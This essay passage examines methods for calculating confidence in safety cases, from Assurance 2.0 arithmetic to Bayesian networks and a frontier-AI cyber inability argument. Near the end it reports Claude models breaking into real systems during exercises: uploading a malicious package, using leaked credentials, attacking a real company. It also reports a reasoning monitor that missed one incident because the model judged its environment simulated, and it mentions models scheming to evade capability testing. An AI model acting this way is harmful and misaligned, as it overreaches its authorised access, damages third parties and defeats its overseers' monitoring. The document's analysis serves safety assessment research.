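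Bloomfield and Rushby also explain why no program can derive such a network from a safety argument. In the argument, the specification and the oracle each support the claim that the software is correct, but nothing connects them. Somebody who knows how the developers made the oracle has to add the connection. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore object that the 2011 aircraft network, whose arrows largely follow the argument, has the complexity of a Bayesian network without the main benefit. They would use simple formulas for most steps, and a network only where the subclaims depend on one another in complicated ways.

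### Checking the logic before the numbers

In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, assessors first look for defeaters and check that each claim follows from its subclaims. They calculate confidence as a probability only if the argument passes. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this protects the method from the NASA counterexamples, because no assessor would accept a subclaim in which they had very little confidence.

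The defence works for the failed probe, but only because of the logical check. An assessor in 2011 who had checked the logic first would also have stopped at the failed probe. Where subclaims cover separate parts of a problem, such as different hazards, Assurance 2.0 also uses a weighted average. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that one weak subclaim among many would hardly affect it. Suppose that 20 equally weighted subclaims cover one hazard each, with confidence of 99 per cent in 19 of them and 70 per cent in the other. If the assessors accept the weak subclaim as true, the average is 97.6 per cent, and only someone who reads the individual figures will notice the problem.

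Bloomfield and Rushby's answer on the division of hazards is less convincing. Two subclaims at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent, but splitting the first into ten subclaims at 95 per cent each raises the average to 90.9 per cent. They call the example contrived and expect confidence in the smaller subclaims to be lower. This may be true of a test campaign split into ten parts, since each part contains less evidence. But if an assessor is 95 per cent confident that engineers have dealt with a whole hazard, the assessor must be at least that confident about each part of it. A better solution is to divide the original hazard's weight among the ten parts, which keeps the average at 72.5 per cent.

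For Zhao's example, Bloomfield and Rushby treat the completeness of the hazard list as a sideclaim, a stated condition that must hold for one step of the argument to be sound. They multiply confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the sideclaim, which gives 89.9 per cent in the optimistic case and 0.09 per cent in the pessimistic one. (They misquote the pessimistic input as 0.01 per cent, and so print 0.009.) This is a clear improvement, but the same multiplication misleads in one of their other examples. Testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and a separate analysis gives 90 per cent. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5 per cent. The assessor is only 90 per cent sure that they are independent, and multiplying 99.5 by 0.9 gives 89.6 per cent, which is less than testing alone gave. Confidence should not fall below 95 per cent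 even if the analysis merely duplicated the tests.

The choice of formula also matters. Bloomfield and Rushby show that three subclaims held with 90, 85 and 80 per cent confidence can give an overall confidence anywhere from 55 to 99.7 per cent, depending on how the assessor thinks they are related. Each formula fits a different relationship, so two assessors who disagree about the relationship could report very different confidence from the same evidence. The first of the three tests addresses whether trained assessors would usually agree.

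Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence*, also start from Assurance 2.0 but replace the probabilities with three values: true, false and uncertain. An assessor marks a claim true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, or if someone can reliably control or monitor what the claim describes. Otherwise the claim is uncertain. In their example, a company wants to show that software finds cracks in photographs as well as experts do on site. The experts might see more cracks on site than in photographs, so the top claim stays uncertain however well the software performs on the test images. This method avoids false precision, but it gives the same verdict for a slight doubt as for a serious one. Hafver and colleagues accept this because they think nobody should approve an argument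 with unresolved uncertainties. They have not yet tested the method on real cases.

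## Calculating confidence in a safety case for frontier AI

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an AI model. They started from an inability argument, which holds that an AI system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a particular harm. Arthur Goemans and colleagues had published a template in 2024 for an inability argument about the misuse of a model for cyberattacks. Its top claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Its two subclaims are that the system would not help attackers with conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel ones.

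Barrett and colleagues chose Assurance 2.0 over Bayesian networks because its documentation was recent and detailed enough to follow, and because its creators said it would avoid Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. Its arithmetic is also simple enough for an executive to check, while a Bayesian network needs more information and computation. Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that Assurance 2.0's simple rules ignore dependence between subclaims. They also noted that, in Diemert's interviews, the only practitioner who thought well of quantitative methods had used Bayesian networks.

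### Seven days to take a model offline

Nobody can test a model for a type of attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring for novel attacks after release. Barrett and colleagues added hypothetical claims to this part that the developer would detect a novel attack and take the system offline within seven days, and that the attack would do less than $1 billion of damage in that time. This part is no longer really an inability argument, because it depends on limiting the harm from an attack that the system might enable.

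The seven-day claim has three subclaims:

- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- The developer revises the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

Each subclaim has its own evidence and sideclaim. For example, one sideclaim states that a test of the shutdown procedure represented real conditions. A further sideclaim states that the three steps follow one another without delay. That makes seven inputs, and Barrett and colleagues gave them illustrative values:

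| Step | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the sideclaim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Removal | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| No delay between steps | – | 0.8 | 0.80 |

They combined the inputs with two rules. If the inputs have confidences *c*₁ to *cₙ*, the product rule gives

confidence = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *cₙ*,

which is correct if the inputs are independent. Here the result is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.80, or about 0.17, which Barrett and colleagues round to 0.2 in one place. The sum-of-doubts rule gives a lower limit:

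confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − *c*₁) + (1 − *c*₂) + … + (1 − *cₙ*)].

The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the limit is −0.5, which Barrett and colleagues rounded up to 0. A result of 0 means that these inputs guarantee nothing about the claim, not that the claim is false. They list independence among the assumptions of this rule too, but the limit holds whether or not the inputs are independent.

They then asked how confident one must be in each input to be 95 per cent confident in the seven-day claim. If confidence is equal across all seven inputs, the product rule requires 0.95^(1/7), or 99.27 per cent, for each, and the sum of doubts requires 99.29 per cent. A safety case with 70 such inputs would need about 99.93 per cent for each. Barrett and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify even 99.3 per cent for claims about future behaviour, such as whether executives would shut down their own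 product.

They had already identified two defeaters: some past attacks went undetected for many weeks, and executives may be under pressure to keep a system online. In a real assessment, these would have stopped the process before any confidence was calculated. The figures are more useful for deciding what to investigate first. In the example, refuting the defeater about detection would raise the result from 0.17 to 0.25, while refuting the one about pressure on executives would raise it only to 0.20.

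### Language models as estimators

The inputs have to come from somebody's judgement. Barrett and colleagues lacked the time and contacts to assemble human experts, so they used a language model to imitate a Delphi panel. In the Delphi method, experts make separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own.

The panel consisted of 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with 40 assigned roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. They answered in rounds until the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points, up to a maximum of five rounds. The final figure was an average weighted towards the instances whose answers changed least between rounds.

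Barrett and colleagues tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions were posted after the model's training data ended, and their outcomes were known. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters. It was also better calibrated, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened, even though the humans could use more recent news.

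A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events will happen. If 40 of the 100 answers were "yes", a forecaster who said 40 per cent every time would be perfectly calibrated. The panel differed most from the humans on questions about politics and organisations, where the outcome often depended on strategic decisions. One such question is whether a company would follow its shutdown procedure.

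The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the template would be upheld. It gave seven of them between 62 and 73 per cent. It gave 19 per cent to the eighth, which was that models might scheme to get around the fine-tuning that testers use to reveal their capabilities. Over ten runs, the standard deviation for each defeater was between 4 and 7 percentage points. Barrett and colleagues saw this consistency as an advantage, but 50 copies of one model have the same training data and can all make the same mistake. A stronger model might forecast better, but its copies would still not be independent experts.

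### From simple rules to a network

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby returned to the seven-day example, left out the sideclaim about delays, and multiplied the other three figures to get 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 = 0.218. They pointed out that the steps need not be independent. By the chain rule of probability, the result is exact if each figure is conditional on the success of the steps before it. For instance, 0.81 must be the confidence in a timely revision given that detection has succeeded. The subclaims about revision and removal are already worded roughly this way.

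The result is exact only for the probability that the developer meets all three deadlines. If detection took two days and revision took three, the developer would miss the first deadline but could still take the system offline within a week. The probability of the seven-day claim could therefore be higher than 0.218.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. Both rules give very low confidence in the top claim of any large argument, and their results depend little on how the argument is built. A developer who adds a second, independent source of evidence ought to become more confident, but under these rules every additional uncertain claim lowers the result. Barrett and colleagues had noticed the same problem and suggested looking for several different arguments for one claim. To detect attacks, for example, a developer could monitor criminals' online chats and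 use reports from companies' security teams. If each source would detect 60 per cent of novel attacks and the two were independent, together they would detect 84 per cent, but a careful attacker might evade both.

A Bayesian network can represent such a shared weakness. In an invented example, an assessor's prior probability that a model lacks a dangerous capability is 0.5. The model takes two evaluations and passes each one if it shows no sign of the capability. The probability of passing each evaluation is 0.95 if the model lacks the capability and 0.19 if it has it.

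If the evaluations are independent, a model with the capability passes both with probability 0.19², or 0.036. A model without the capability passes both with probability 0.95², or 0.9025. After two passes, the belief that the model lacks the capability is 0.9025/(0.9025 + 0.036), or 0.96.

Now suppose that the 0.19 has a particular cause. There is a 10 per cent chance that the testers failed to draw the capability out, perhaps because they used poor prompts or gave the model too few tools. In that case a capable model always passes. Otherwise it passes each evaluation with probability 0.1. The probability of passing one evaluation is unchanged, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, but the probability of passing both is three times as high:

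| | Independent evaluations | Shared testing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Capable model passes one | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Capable model passes both | 0.036 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.109 |
| Belief that the model lacks the capability, after two passes | 0.96 | 0.89 |

The remaining doubt is almost three times as large, although the test results are the same. Because of the shared problem, further evaluations by the same testers could never raise the belief above 0.90. Checking the testers' methods would help more. If that check reduced the chance of failure from 10 to 1 per cent, the same two passes would support a belief of 0.98.

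Somebody has to think of the connection, as in Bloomfield and Rushby's software-testing network. Here the connection is a node for the quality of the testing, with an arrow to each result. Somebody also has to estimate the 10 per cent, and for a new AI model there may be no data to base it on.

### What is harder about AI

Tests for cyber misuse are hard to make realistic because the harm depends on what attackers do with the model after its release. Barrett and colleagues note that relevant data may not exist or may not apply to future conditions. Developers also have no equivalent of the standards for aircraft and car software, which specify how much assurance is enough for a given level of risk.

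Unknown hazards create a circular problem. If a developer accepts a remaining doubt about whether monitoring would catch a novel attack, Assurance 2.0 requires it to assess the risk. But the developer can't estimate how likely or how harmful an attack is when nobody knows what it would look like. Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more, so that the argument depends less on foreseeing each attack.

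The inability argument no longer fits the strongest models. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target.

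These models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released products. The template's first subclaim is about a system without safeguards, so a developer could hardly defend it for models like these. The incidents show that the models can carry out attacks themselves, though not how much they would help a human attacker.

A developer would now have to argue that the safeguards work. Anthropic found that the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. But a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. The model's judgement and the monitor can therefore fail for the same reason.

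The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. It happened in a test rather than in customer use, but the delay of about seven months makes it harder to believe a claim that monitoring will detect every novel attack within a day.

Anthropic found no sign of misbehaviour this serious in its tests before release. When it later recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems. The difference between the models also shows that a developer who releases a new model every few months can't assume that the old model's test results still apply.

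### Whether these are safety cases at all

Ibrahim Habli, who co-wrote the 2011 aircraft paper, has since criticised the way AI researchers use safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that researchers have borrowed the name and the prestige of safety cases but not enough of the method. AI researchers often justify the approach by its record in other industries, but Feakins and colleagues reply that this record is relevant only if AI researchers also use the techniques behind it.

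Feakins and colleagues mainly object that many of these arguments begin when the model is finished. The developer tests it, finds nothing unacceptable and concludes that it is safe to release. They compare this with aviation, where an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument. For an AI model, those decisions would include what to leave out of the training data and whether to adopt an architecture that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

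Feakins and colleagues also find the hazards poorly defined. One influential framework covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model with badly specified goals becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that threshold, and who decides. They also criticise the cyber template for supporting its claim of "no risk" from novel attacks directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. Barrett and colleagues' expansion partly fills that gap.

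These objections matter for any calculation of confidence. The product rule and a Bayesian network both start from the claims somebody has written down, so a hazard the developer overlooked does not lower the result. Feakins and colleagues recommend hazard logs, risk assessments and arguments that cover a model's whole life, but they do not propose a calculation. They expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly on such uncertain systems.

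The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has sponsored much of this work, offers a partial answer. Its *Safety cases at AISI* dates from 2024, so it is not a direct response. It describes the early examples as sketches, meant to map uncertainties and open problems, that should not be expected to give high confidence. AISI argues that a detailed sketch is easier to check for holes than a general argument, even if some of its details are guesses.

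This is a good defence of the cyber template as research, because Barrett and colleagues found real weaknesses in it by trying to quantify one small part. But the defence does not apply once a developer uses a similar argument to justify releasing a model, and it does not address the objection about design decisions.

### How Anthropic reports its confidence

Anthropic has published several reports that argue, as a safety case does, from claims and evidence to a conclusion about risk, and it states the overall conclusions in words. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) set out its argument in numbered claims and subclaims. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Claude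 Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on AI systems automating research and development. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from such automation was very low.

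In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic explained that the change reflected "increased uncertainty" after the cybersecurity incidents. So the rating combines the size of the risk with confidence in the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that separates them:

*R* = *P*ₒₖ × *R*ₒₖ + (1 − *P*ₒₖ) × *R*ₙₒₜ ₒₖ.

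Here *P*ₒₖ is confidence in the argument, *R*ₒₖ is the risk if the argument is correct, and *R*ₙₒₜ ₒₖ is the risk if it is not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of a catastrophe is one in 100,000 if the argument is correct and one in 100 if it is not. With 99 per cent confidence in the argument, the overall risk is about 1.1 in 10,000. If confidence falls to 95 per cent, the overall risk rises to about 5.1 in 10,000, even though the risk if the argument is correct is unchanged. A reader told only that the risk had gone from "very low" to "low" couldn't tell how large the change was.

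The August report breaks the expected harm from misalignment into factors that multiply together, but rates most of them in words. Several of those ratings also depend on the same premise, that the models are unlikely to be able to undermine Anthropic's oversight unnoticed. If that premise is wrong, the absence of observed misbehaviour is much weaker evidence, and several of the low ratings could be wrong at once.
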